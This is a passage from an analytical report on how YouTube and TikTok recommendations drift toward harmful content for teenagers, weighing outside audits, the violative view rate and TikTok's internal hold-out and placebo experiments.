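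This is the most direct evidence here on induced concept shift, because the researchers controlled what people were offered and then measured what they believed. It makes a large, immediate effect on opinion unlikely, but it can't rule out slow drift. If one session moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the change reliably. A hundred such sessions would move opinions by one standard deviation if none of the effect faded. Much of it probably would fade, but a short experiment can't measure how much.

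The political studies therefore give little support to the idea that YouTube routinely radicalises ordinary viewers. They do less to rule out slow effects, or effects on a few people who already have an unusual interest.

### Accounts registered to 13-year-old girls

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of social media, has tested what YouTube recommends to a girl who has just watched a video about eating disorders. It counts a video as harmful if its researchers judge that the video breaks YouTube's policy. Since April 2023, the policy has prohibited videos that glorify eating disorders, give instructions for them, or show behaviour that viewers could imitate, such as severely restricting calories.

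For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), researchers registered an account as a 13-year-old girl in the United States. They opened 100 videos that she might find by searching for popular eating-disorder terms and recorded the top ten recommendations beside each one, clearing the account's history between videos. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 638 concerned eating disorders or weight loss, including 344 that were harmful. Fifty involved self-harm or suicide.

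A smaller test with an account in Ireland gave similar results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025) recorded ten recommendations beside each of ten eating-disorder videos. It classed 33 of the 100 recommendations as harmful and 72 as related to eating disorders or weight loss. One harmful video showed a day's food totaling 217 calories.

The researchers also reported videos to YouTube. In the American test, YouTube took no action on 81 of 100. In the Irish test, 22 of 28 were still available without restrictions two weeks later. YouTube had removed two and age-restricted one, and a creator had made the other three private. The published table counts the three private videos as removed, which somewhat overstates YouTube's response.

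By July 2026, the proportion of recommendations to young girls that contained harmful eating-disorder content had fallen to one in nine. This is the main result of a new report, *Up Next*, as given on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's campaign page *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as one in three. British coverage often used figures for the UK account alone, which fell from one in four to one in ten. Comparing the UK's one in ten with the international one in three would exaggerate the improvement.

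Google, which owns YouTube, told reporters it had a "steadfast" commitment to stopping the spread of harmful content, according to MyJoyOnline. The Polish news site Interia reports that Google said all the videos the report identified broke its rules and that it had removed them, but that it allows videos about recovery. The removals support the campaigners' classification of those videos, though YouTube acted on them only after an outside group had found them.

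### How much the teenage tests can show

The 2024 report's method can't test its claim that YouTube sends girls down a rabbit hole. Each simulation takes a single step from an eating-disorder video, and clearing the history prevents the feed from becoming narrower or more extreme over time. The results apply to a girl who has already found one such video. They don't show how often YouTube recommends these videos to 13-year-olds in general, or how many girls watch them.

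Some recommendations will also inevitably be related to the video being watched. A sidebar beside a cookery video shows more cookery, so a high share of weight-loss videos beside an eating-disorder video isn't surprising. But YouTube says it doesn't allow the harmful videos at all, so their share should be compared with zero, and the test can show without a control account that YouTube is failing to enforce its rules.

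The size of the improvement is uncertain. The UK test in 2026 covered 100 recommendations, according to Interia, and the 2024 test is assumed here to have been the same size. Recommendations beside the same video tend to resemble one another. If that tripled the variance, the fall from 25 to 10 could plausibly be due to chance, though chance would be an unlikely explanation if every recommendation were independent. The international comparison rests on more data, since the American test in 2024 had 100 starting videos.

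Its cause is also unclear. YouTube may have changed its ranking, removed more videos, or both, and creators may have switched to new code words that searches for the old ones miss. *YouTube calls safety ‘top priority’ after study into child eating-disorder content* (Howse, 2026) reports the campaigners' view that stronger regulation may be helping. But American accounts reportedly had similar results to those in Britain, where new duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. YouTube could have made the same changes everywhere in response to European rules, or for other reasons. There was no comparison group of accounts still using the old system.

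The same tests recorded whether YouTube showed panels directing people to support services. In the earlier European test, these panels appeared in only two of 27 countries, France and Germany. Gutelle (2026), in *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do*, reports that by 2026 they appeared for some coded search terms, while dozens of harmful videos still had none. A panel may help someone who sees it, but none of the tests measured whether anyone followed the link.

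### Why the results differ

The teenage tests measure exposure, or what YouTube recommends, while the browsing studies measure consumption, or what people watch. A girl who is recommended many harmful videos but watches none has high exposure and zero consumption. Consumption is arguably the better measure of influence for adults' political viewing, but a thumbnail or title that praises starvation may do some harm to a child even if she doesn't click. A platform is responsible for what it recommends whether or not she clicks.

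Average users and heavy users can also have very different experiences. The counterfactual bot study accounts for this better than most methods because it oversampled people who had watched a lot of far-right content. But the researchers could identify these people only by what they had already watched. Someone who is vulnerable to eating disorders and has watched two dieting videos would have much the same history as someone who is merely curious. The teenage tests don't include vulnerable users, because each simulated girl is given an age and a search term but has no actual vulnerability.

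The biggest difference between far-right videos and eating-disorder videos is what a viewer's preference means. If a man watches far-right videos because he agrees with them, one can argue that the recommender is respecting his choice. A person with an eating disorder may seek out starvation videos because of the illness. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* raises the question of whether a platform that can infer such a disorder may, or even must, override the person's expressed wish to see dieting videos. Suppose dieting videos would make up 90% of what someone watched if left to choose alone, and the feed offers 60%. The feed is moderating by the standard of the counterfactual bots, but few doctors would find that many dieting videos reassuring.

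The studies also examined different systems. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 mostly predate YouTube's changes, the bots ran in 2023, and the latest teenage tests come from 2026. Even within one study, YouTube's sidebar and homepage responded differently. A finding about one of them is weak evidence about the other in a different year, and researchers who disagree about "the algorithm" may have tested different algorithms. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their findings apply only after 2019.

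Outside tests of TikTok, described in the next section, raise many of the same questions about exposure and choice.

### The violative view rate

YouTube measures harmful viewing by its violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube explains in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that reviewers check a sample and decide which videos break the rules. It has tracked the rate since 2017 and calls it the primary metric for its work on responsibility. The NZ Herald reported that the rate was 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020, down from 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier.

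The measure's random sampling catches videos that automatic detection misses, and counting views gives more weight to the prohibited videos that more people saw. But a low rate can still mean a lot of views. YouTube's short videos alone average over 200 billion views a day (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026, *Measuring Risk II*), so a rate of 0.1% would mean over 200 million daily views of prohibited videos.

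A rate of 0.17% across YouTube is compatible with a finding that a third of recommendations beside certain videos are harmful. Suppose one view in 2,000 is of an eating-disorder video, and each viewer then watches one recommended video. If a third of those recommended videos are harmful, they would add harmful views equal to one in 6,000 of the original total, or about 0.017%. This would be a serious problem for the girls affected but would barely change the overall rate.

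The rate also depends on YouTube's rules. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that it will rise if the rules expand to cover a new type of content. This happened in 2025, when stricter rules on gambling videos caused a slight increase, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The rate can therefore rise even if viewers' behaviour stays the same. To measure drift with the rate, YouTube would have to apply the same rules to old and new samples.

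Even with fixed rules, the violative view rate can't detect harm from repeatedly watching videos that YouTube permits, because none of those views count as violative, no matter how many of the videos one person watches. YouTube, as quoted by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, has said that videos comparing physical features or idealising certain body weights may be harmless singly but "could be problematic for some teens if viewed in repetition".

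Prohibiting the videos would solve only part of the problem. In an invented example, a thousand teenagers each watch 1,000 videos a month, and 2,000 of the million views are of body-comparison videos.

| Who watches the body-comparison videos | Rate if YouTube permits them | Rate if YouTube prohibits them |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 teenagers, 2 videos each | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10 teenagers, 200 videos each | 0% | 0.2% |

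The rate is the same in both rows, whatever the rules, so it wouldn't change if the feed moved from the first pattern to the second over a year, even though ten teenagers would then be seeing about seven such videos a day. A platform would need to count views per person to notice the shift.

The rate also can't detect drift toward unrelated items, because a video doesn't break any rules just by being unrelated to what someone came for. An internal document that Chapman and Steinberg found in court records suggests that such drift was once a known drawback of maximising viewing time. A senior YouTube engineer wrote that doing so meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had when coming to YouTube". The company began measuring satisfaction alongside engagement in 2016.

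### What YouTube could measure

YouTube evidently has more detailed data than it publishes. According to documents for a 2019 strategy meeting, also released through lawsuits against the company, American teenagers watched an average of 88 minutes a day, and 7% of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights. In a survey, 13% of people aged 13 to 24 regretted some of their use. By 2024, an internal strategy document's list of the biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing included low-quality recommendations that can normalise unhealthy beliefs or behaviour. Lawyers suing the company had reason to pick out unflattering documents, and these figures don't show that recommendations caused the problems.

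YouTube can measure viewing by age and time of day, and can ask people how they feel about their viewing. Its European risk assessment for 2025 reports the violative view rate (the share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules) and lists safeguards against repeated recommendations of body-image videos. Chapman and Steinberg found no data in it on whether those safeguards work. In a discussion of goals for 2025, YouTube staff also wrote that they didn't know whether the company's break and bedtime reminders worked.

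A useful measure would count how many body-comparison videos each teenager watches in a week and report figures for the heaviest viewers as well as the average. YouTube could then compare the figures from before and after it introduced its limit on repetition. Withholding the limit from a random group of teenagers just to measure its effect would be hard to justify. But YouTube introduced the limit in the United States in 2023 and promised to extend it to other countries during 2024, so for a time similar teenagers elsewhere didn't have it. If heavy repeated viewing fell in the United States but stayed level in those countries until they got the limit, and then fell there too, that would be good evidence that the limit worked. YouTube should still have the viewing records it would need to check this.

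## Outside tests of TikTok's For You feed

TikTok's For You feed plays one short video at a time, with no sidebar of other videos to choose from. Viewers respond mainly by watching, skipping or liking. To measure drift, outside researchers must therefore either decide how a simulated viewer reacts to each video or find out what real people watched.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) let a language model control their simulated accounts' reactions. For *The Looks Trap*, a late-2026 report, the campaigners who tested YouTube's eating-disorder recommendations used accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. A project described in Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok's Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health* will study viewing histories that young people donated.

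| | Drift audit | *The Looks Trap* | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 68 simulated adults aged 18–24 | Six simulated 13-year-old boys | Over 10,000 young people |
| Location | US | US, UK and Ireland | UK |
| Viewing | About an hour a day for 9 or 15 days | Two hours | Whatever each person's archive covers |
| Reactions | Fixed rules, applied by a language model | A script that changed after an hour | The young people's own |

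### How the drift audit worked

Pecher and colleagues gave each account an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and a stance for or against. Cooking served as a neutral comparison. To build a history, most accounts searched for phrases on their topic and then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. They began scrolling the For You feed a day later.

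For each video, the language model read the description and a transcript of the speech. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account skipped it after one or two seconds. The rules stayed the same, so the accounts' interests couldn't change. Any drift had to come from a change in what the feed showed, whether the recommender caused it or creators had posted more about the topic.

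The audit measures three kinds of drift. One is the change in the share of videos on any of the account's interests. Another is the balance between the polarising topic and cooking, on a scale from −1 (all cooking) to 1 (all polarising). The paper describes the scale in words, and this formula fits the description:

(polarising − cooking) / (polarising + cooking)

Thirteen political videos and five cooking videos score 8/18, or 0.44. The third measure uses the same scale for stance, where 1 means every video on the topic supports it. Because the formula leaves out unrelated videos, a half-hour with one climate video, no cooking and 49 unrelated videos scores 1, the same as a half-hour of only climate videos. The raw counts are therefore more informative for rare topics.

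The language model both selected which videos the account watched and counted the relevant ones, so if it missed a relevant video, the account skipped it and the count left it out. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified topics with 95% to 98% accuracy and stances with 90% to 100%. The researchers found these videos by searching, which they acknowledge may have favoured clear-cut examples.

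### Cooking takes over, except from politics

Half of the first 64 accounts began with viewing histories in both cooking and a polarising topic. About 70% of their feed soon matched these topics, but almost all of the matching videos were about cooking. Only the accounts whose polarising topic was US politics saw even a small number of videos on it. After three days, the researchers used the accounts to watch another 25 polarising videos, which hardly changed their feeds.

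The other 32 accounts, eight per topic, began with only a polarising topic but still watched any cooking videos that came up later.

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | Per account per day | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | Politics stayed ahead, with cooking at about 25% |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | Cooking moved ahead after five days |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 | Cooking passed half the feed near the end |
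| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | Cooking took over |

Pecher and colleagues call the pattern for the last three topics a neutralising drift and see signs that TikTok suppresses them. The growth of cooking has a simpler explanation, since the accounts followed a rule that would produce a feedback loop. If 5% of the videos a new account sees are about cooking and 0.1% are about climate change, then after 100 videos the account has probably liked five cooking videos and no climate videos, which gives the recommender evidence of only one interest. Testing accounts that skipped cooking videos would show how much of the decline came from competition with cooking.

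The loop can't explain the start of the test, when every account in this group had just liked 25 videos on its topic and none on cooking. The political accounts got many political videos within about a day, while the climate accounts got almost no climate videos at any point. Differences in the supply of videos may be part of the reason, although the most popular hashtags for US politics and vaccines had each been used roughly 20 to 30 million times. Those totals include old posts, and many of the vaccine posts may date from the pandemic. But the researchers found that TikTok often blocked searches about climate change, which suggests that the company treats the topic differently on purpose.

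In the political feeds, the share of relevant videos fell to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as exploration. In an audit that ended on the third day, the dip could have looked like a lasting move toward unrelated items.

### Which side the feed favoured

Accounts with one political stance mostly saw videos that matched it, and the feed treated both sides about equally (p = 0.94). Neither group drifted further toward its own side or toward the other. Because these accounts skipped opposing videos, they were a weak test of whether the system favors one side on its own.

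The researchers therefore ran four more accounts for nine days in January 2026. These accounts had searched for both praise and criticism of Donald Trump, and they watched videos from both sides. The stance score fell from about −0.7 to about −0.8. By the formula above, critical videos rose from 85% to 90% of the political total, so most of the imbalance was there from the start.

The published p-value for this imbalance, about 2 × 10⁻²², overstates the evidence. If the same test counted each of the four accounts once, its p-value couldn't be below 0.029, so it must have treated repeated sessions from one account as independent. All four accounts also ran during the same nine days, and Pecher and colleagues note that current events may explain the result. They also note that earlier audits, including one during the 2024 election, found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos. Both findings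 could be correct, since the audits covered different periods.

Accounts seeded with flat-earth videos saw far more on the subject than accounts seeded with videos debunking them. The debunking accounts averaged eight relevant videos in 15 days. Accounts seeded with anti-vaccine videos averaged two. Since the feed kept recommending one kind of misinformation and almost none of another, findings on a single topic may not hold for misinformation on TikTok in general.

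### Six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys

*The Looks Trap* concerns looksmaxxing, an online subculture in which young men try to improve their appearance, sometimes by dangerous methods. The campaign group that produced the report is now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Its researchers classed as harmful any posts that promoted those methods, eating disorders or self-harm, among other things.

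Clubic's *TikTok recommande des vidéos de looksmaxxing qui vantent des méthodes extrêmes* reports that the researchers opened two accounts in each of the three countries. For an hour, they scrolled the For You feed and liked videos about physique, looksmaxxing or self-harm. They then made ten searches for looksmaxxing, some with deliberate misspellings, and followed accounts devoted to it. In the second hour, they liked only harmful videos.

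This method can in principle detect a rabbit hole, unlike the 2024 YouTube test, which cleared the account's history between videos. UA.News' *TikTok polecał filmy o samookaleczeniu testowym kontom nastolatków*, relaying an Ars Technica report, gives the total as 6,781 recommended posts. If all of them came from the two hours of scrolling, each account saw about 565 an hour, or one every 6.4 seconds, which is around two and a half times the pace of a typical user of the Chinese platform in the sleep experiment.

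According to *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page about the report, one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. At the test accounts' average pace, they would have seen roughly 75 and 47 posts by then. A user scrolling at TikTok's typical pace would take about 20 minutes to see 75 posts.

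Quoting only the shortest time any of several accounts took to reach a harmful post can also make such posts seem more common than they are. Suppose one post in 200 is harmful and six accounts each see 75 posts. The chance that at least one account sees a harmful post is about 90%, though most accounts will probably see none. The median time across all six accounts would be a better measure of what a new user can expect.

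The finding that one post in four broke TikTok's rules in the second hour is based on many more posts. Clubic reports one rule-breaking post every 29 seconds, or about 745 across six accounts in an hour. If those were a quarter of the total, the accounts saw about 2,980 posts in the second hour and 3,800 in the first. The published figures are therefore consistent.

The researchers themselves judged whether the posts broke the rules. In the replies reported by Clubic and UA.News, TikTok objects to how the accounts behaved but doesn't address how the researchers classified individual posts. Google, by contrast, accepted that the YouTube videos in the campaigners' 2026 report had broken its rules.

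### Nineteen times how many?

The accounts reportedly received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations in the second hour as in the first. The campaign page, Clubic and UA.News all give this ratio without the underlying counts.

The six accounts together probably received between 1 and 39 such posts in the first hour. The lower limit is 1 because one account received such a post within five minutes. The second hour had at most 745, if every suicide and self-harm post counted as breaking TikTok's rules, and dividing 745 by 19 gives the upper limit of 39. The table shows how much the meaning of the ratio varies within that range.

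| First hour | Second hour | Share of second-hour posts | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.6% | 3 to 790 |
| 5 | 95 | 3.2% | 8 to 60 |
| 20 | 380 | 13% | 12 to 31 |

Each account sees about three of these posts in an hour in the top row and about 63 in the bottom row. Either rate would be a failure to protect a 13-year-old, but the feeds would be very different. The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals, because they assume that posts arrive independently, and a single account could have received most of them.

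Even with the counts, the ratio wouldn't measure how far the feed drifts by itself, because the researchers changed the accounts' behaviour between the two hours. The campaign page describes this change as simulating worsening body anxiety. In this report's terms, the researchers imposed a concept shift on the accounts and measured how the feed adapted. The increase may have come partly from likes in the first hour and partly from the searches, the follows or the narrower choice of likes in the second.

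Two comparison groups of six accounts each would help separate these causes. The first group could repeat the first hour's behaviour for a second hour, with no searches or follows. If their self-harm recommendations also rose 19-fold, the change of script would have made little difference. The second group could like looksmaxxing videos but skip anything about self-harm. A rise in self-harm recommendations for these accounts would be the most worrying result, because an interest in appearance alone would have caused it. The simulations of mixed viewers described earlier show how this could happen if people who watch looksmaxxing videos also watch self-harm videos.

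The same group used a better design in 2022, running accounts side by side so that the time and the news were the same for each. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* describes a test with two new accounts in each country, and The Independent's *TikTok's 'thermonuclear' algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users* reports that some of the accounts had usernames that referred to weight loss. The test found harmful content every 39 seconds, compared with every 29 seconds in 2026, but the definitions and behaviour differed between the tests, so the change isn't evidence that TikTok got worse.

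### Do teenagers behave like this?

TikTok's main objection to *The Looks Trap* is that teenagers don't use the app the way its test accounts did. According to Clubic, a spokesperson told WIRED that accounts designed to watch only looksmaxxing content are far from normal use. UA.News reports that TikTok also said such content is neither unique to TikTok nor popular there.

The drift audit gives this objection some support. When accounts had a second interest in cooking, most of the polarising topics nearly disappeared from their feeds. A boy who likes football and comedy as well as looksmaxxing might therefore see much less harmful content than the six accounts did. But his feed might instead resemble those of the political accounts, where the main topic stayed ahead of cooking for the whole test. The published results don't show which is more likely, because neither test gave a simulated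 teenager a mixture of interests.

As with the YouTube tests, the objection is weaker for posts that break the platform's own rules, because the feed should show none of them however a teenager behaves. The boys most at risk may also behave most like the test accounts, liking every video on the subject and searching for more, so average behaviour would be the wrong standard for them.

Surveys suggest that real teenagers come across similar material. *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that about one in three English secondary school students had seen self-harm content online in the past month, mostly in their feeds and without looking for it. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide-prevention charity, found in a 2025 survey that many 13- to 17-year-olds routinely saw harmful content about suicide, self-harm, depression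 or eating disorders.

These surveys are evidence that real children see such content, not only artificial accounts. But they rely on memory, cover several platforms and let each child decide what counts, so they can't confirm the rate of one post in four or show that feeds get worse as someone keeps watching. Amnesty International tested three manually run accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France and also concluded that TikTok steers vulnerable young people toward depressive and suicidal content, but these accounts were artificial too and may not reflect what real children see.

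Researchers could test TikTok's objection by varying how often the test accounts like looksmaxxing videos. Some accounts would like all of them, some half and some one in ten, and all would otherwise watch videos about ordinary interests. If accounts that liked one in ten still received many rule-breaking posts, the objection would fail. If only the accounts that liked the most looksmaxxing videos received these posts, the risk would fall mostly on a small group of users, and TikTok would need to look for that group in its own data.

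The drift audit was also unrealistic in some ways. Its accounts were new, used TikTok's web version and reacted to every relevant video with the same three signals, whereas real people often watch a video without liking or bookmarking it. The accounts were registered as adults, but Pecher and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no difference between youth and adult accounts in exposure to harmful content on TikTok, which suggests that the age setting may matter less than one would hope.

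### Viewing histories from real teenagers

Donated viewing histories avoid the realism objection because they record what real young people watched. European and British data-protection law gives users a right to a copy of their own data. The University of Cambridge (2025) describes an earlier study led by Amy Orben, in which about 500 pupils aged 13 to 18 shared data from TikTok and Instagram while researchers tracked their mood. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, by Yap, Skeggs and colleagues, reports a two-week study of whether the method is practical with this age group.

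Orben has since collected TikTok data from over 10,000 young people in the UK. A team led by Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech will analyse the data with a four-year, $1.7 million grant. Georgia Tech's February 2026 announcement of the project describes plans but no results.

The sample is large enough to estimate how much harmful content young people see and how unevenly it is spread among them. As in the Kuaishou data, it will still contain few examples of rare cases. If one in 1,000 people has a feed dominated by eating-disorder videos, the sample would include about ten of them. It could include fewer, since people who are ill or ashamed of what they watch may be less willing to share it. TikTok may also have removed some of the videos by the time researchers try to open them, and the worst videos are presumably the most likely to be missing.

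Watch histories also suffer from algorithmic confounding, so they can't by themselves separate a person's choices from the algorithm's effects. If gym videos rise from 10% to 30% of a boy's watch history over three months, either his interest or the feed may have changed first.

Start times, if the histories record them, would help because the gap between one video and the next shows roughly how long he watched. If he began watching gym videos for longer before the feed offered more of them, his interest probably led the change. If the feed changed first, the recommender is a more likely cause, but a friend's recommendation or a new trend could produce the same sequence. He might also have watched for longer only because the system had become better at choosing gym videos he liked, as may have happened on Kuaishou.

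The Georgia Tech team plans to add simulations with realistic AI-generated feeds. Its method will be similar to that of the YouTube study with counterfactual bots, which team member Homa Hosseinmardi led. An artificial feed lets researchers change the recommendations while keeping the viewer the same. However, the researchers choose its rules, so they would need to check that it responds to a viewer as TikTok's feed does.

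The histories could also improve tests on the real feed. They should show how quickly teenagers skip, how many interests they have and how often they finish harmful videos. TikTok would find it much harder to dismiss a simulated account that followed these patterns than one that likes everything on a single subject. Researchers could give pairs of accounts the same realistic history, have one account in each pair start skipping body-image videos, and measure how long the feed takes to respond.

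TikTok itself can use a hold-out group of real users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that the company kept a safety change from 10% of its American users to measure the effect on engagement.

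## Internal measurement at TikTok and Instagram

Platforms can run tests that outside researchers can't. TikTok has given randomly chosen users a different feed, and Instagram has asked users how they feel and then checked what it had shown them. Both companies included teenagers. Most of the evidence about this work comes from leaks and lawsuits, so it mixes company documents, press reports and allegations that the companies dispute.

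### The safeguard and the people who didn't get it

TikTok built a safeguard to stop its For You feed from showing someone one distressing video after another. Many such videos break no rule, so removing prohibited posts wouldn't solve the problem. CBS News' *TikTok employees raised concerns that app could be addictive* (2025) quotes a TikTok safety employee describing how a user who looks up fitness or dieting can be shown videos about losing weight, and soon a feed almost entirely about disordered eating. She appears in an edited video released by North Carolina's justice department, and TikTok says the video takes internal conversations out of context.

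TikTok gave the safeguard to about 90% of its American users and kept the other 10%, roughly 15 million people, on the old feed. Engineers call this design a backtest. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes a confidential company document that explains the decision as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and measuring how the safeguard affected the number of people using the app each day.

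The dates below come from press accounts of that document, a public letter to TikTok from US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), and Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, which summarises New York's amended complaint.

| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | TikTok develops the safeguard | Allegation |
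| December 2021 | TikTok announces that it is testing ways to break up clusters of similar videos | Public statement, cited by the senators |
| Early 2022 | TikTok starts to deploy the safeguard and withholds it from 10% of US users | Allegation, and company document quoted in the press |
| March 2023 | An internal review recommends a smaller and shorter test | Company document quoted in the press |
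| 4 August 2026 | Bloomberg Businessweek reveals the experiment | Press report |
| 19 August 2026 | The senators send TikTok 13 questions | Public letter |
| 31 August 2026 | New York files its amended complaint under seal | Court record |
| 7 October 2026 | The complaint becomes public | Court record |

In *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features*, Carville and Mekelburg date the start of the experiment to 2021. Both dates could be right if TikTok ran small trials before the main launch. The test lasted up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, and the senators have asked for the exact start and end dates.

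A 16-year-old from New York State died by suicide in February 2022, a few weeks after TikTok assigned his account to the hold-out group. TikTok's internal review found that most of the videos he saw in his last two weeks had distressing themes but didn't break TikTok's rules. As Biometric Update points out, the findings don't establish that TikTok caused his death. Nobody can know what he would have watched or how he would have felt if the safeguard had been on.

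### What New York claims and what TikTok denies

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in October 2024 under the state's consumer-protection laws, so the case depends partly on whether TikTok misled people about safety. A judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). In *NY Panel Skeptical Of TikTok Bid To Ax AG's Addiction Suit*, Runyeon (2026) reports that appeal judges also sounded doubtful about TikTok's arguments for dismissal. TikTok agreed in September 2026 to pay Alabama up to $300 million to settle a similar case, but other states' claims are still pending.

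In its court filing, TikTok confirms that some users in its tests keep "the original experience", but denies James's allegation that this makes the platform less safe for them. The two sides are using different baselines. Nothing had changed for the hold-out group since the month before the launch, but unlike everyone else, these users lacked a protection that TikTok had already built and could have switched on for them. Comparing them with everyone else seems fairer, at least if TikTok had good reason to think the safeguard worked.

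### Why withhold a safeguard at all?

A random hold-out group is the best way to learn whether a safeguard works, because outside changes such as the end of the school term affect users with and without the safeguard. The contamination described earlier can still distort the comparison.

A comparison matters because safety features can have no effect or backfire, as the sleep reminders on the Chinese platform did. Blackburn and Blumenthal, who call TikTok's decision depraved, accept that companies commonly test whether a feature works. A former leader of a TikTok safety team made a narrower criticism to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web. He said the group was too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos.

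Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* contrasts the 90/10 split with Google's practice of trying new features on a small group first, and infers that TikTok already suspected the change was an improvement. That is plausible, but starting small isn't necessarily less harmful when the feature is a safeguard. With 150 million users, giving it to 1% and making the rest wait two weeks would leave users unprotected for 2.1 billion user-days. Withholding it from 10% for a year means 5.5 billion. By this count, the 10% group does less harm only if the test lasts under about 139 days, so the length of TikTok's test is at least as hard to defend as the split.

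The internal review similarly recommended holding out less than 1% of users for seven days, and noted that 1% would still be at least 1.8 million people. Over seven days, that is about 13 million user-days. TikTok says that the 2022 test was routine and that it has since refined its testing.

### How large a group the question needs

The necessary size depends on what the company wants to measure. Suppose one user in 1,000 gets a feed dominated by distressing videos, and the safeguard halves that share. Suppose also that TikTok has 150 million users and 60% of them open the app on a given day. The last column shows the smallest relative change in daily use that a single-day comparison would reliably detect.

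| People held out | People with such a feed | People the safeguard would have protected | Smallest detectable change in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | 31 | About 15 | 1.3% |
| 1.5 million | 1,500 | 750 | 0.2% |
| 15 million | 15,000 | 7,500 | 0.06% |

In this example, 31,000 people are enough to show that the safeguard works. If it prevented only a tenth of these feeds, the test would need about 800,000 people. A group of 15 million would be useful mainly for detecting tiny changes in engagement or studying small subgroups. These numbers are invented, but TikTok could have made the same calculation from its own logs before it chose 10%.

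With a very large group, the company could in principle also measure rare and severe outcomes, such as hospital admissions. But it would then be waiting for people to be seriously harmed, when it could count what they were being shown and stop much sooner.

### When to stop, and whom to leave out

A stopping rule states in advance which result will end a test. The review's seven-day limit, a simple stopping rule, would probably be long enough to measure a change in what people see, but too short to show whether their interests or moods recover, which may take months.

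TikTok could instead check the feeds of the worst-affected users every day, and give everyone the safeguard once it is clearly helping. Frequent checking makes false positives more likely. If the safeguard has no effect, ten checks at the usual 5% threshold produce a false positive about 19% of the time. But a false positive would only mean that everyone gets the safeguard early, which is a minor mistake. Once both groups have the safeguard, TikTok could keep surveying them to look for slower effects.

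Leaving minors out of the hold-out group protects them but makes it harder to learn whether the safeguard works for them. Engineers could partly solve this by giving every minor the safeguard and having the old algorithm rank the same videos in the background. They could then count the distressing videos that the old feed would have shown. But minors never respond to the hidden ranking, so the comparison can't reproduce a feedback loop.

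The senators say that TikTok's December 2021 announcement didn't disclose that some users would go without the protection. TikTok could have disclosed this without spoiling the test, because users could know about the test without knowing which group they were in. A platform could also ask adults to volunteer and then randomly assign them to groups, though volunteers may differ from other users. To include minors, it would need their parents' consent, and most parents who understood the test would probably refuse.

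### Engagement as the measure of a safety feature

Engagement is a poor measure of whether a safeguard protects people, because a rise or fall in engagement doesn't show whether they are better off. If someone in distress watches sad videos until three in the morning, a safeguard that interrupts this may look like a failure because it reduces time in the app. A safeguard could also look like a success, as in Facebook's demotion experiment, where interactions rose slightly.

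Tracking daily use is still reasonable, because a safeguard that drives people to another app without one may protect nobody, as in the earlier model of harm outside the platform. Pixel Envy raises the harder question of whether TikTok would have considered withdrawing the safeguard if daily use had fallen.

Silicon's *TikTok Aware Design Harmful To Children, Complaint Says* reports an allegation in Kentucky's lawsuit that TikTok's measures of success for its 60-minute limit on teenagers' screen time included public trust gained through media coverage, but not a reduction in screen time. In an internal experiment, the limit's prompts cut average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok allegedly planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, which would be something like a stopping rule for reducing use too much. TikTok said it stands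 by its efforts to protect children.

The senators asked what the hold-out experiment had shown about exposure to harmful content. TikTok declined to give them the internal document, citing the continuing litigation, according to 24ur's *Razkrili dokumente*. It is therefore still unclear from the public record whether the safeguard worked, even though TikTok withheld it from about 15 million people to measure its effects.

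### A reset button that allegedly did nothing

New York's complaint also describes tests of Algo Refresh, a button TikTok introduced in March 2023 to let users reset their recommendations. In what TikTok allegedly called "ghost" experiments, randomly chosen users pressed the button and the app behaved as if it had worked, but did not reset their recommendations.

| Test in 2023 | Alleged size of the placebo group |
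|---|---|
| Before the March launch | Over 19,000 |
| April | Over 28,000 |
| May | Over 16,000 |

The groups total more than 63,000 placements, though some people may have been in more than one. The users included teenagers and children, according to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who got a working reset, and measured time in the app and advertising revenue.

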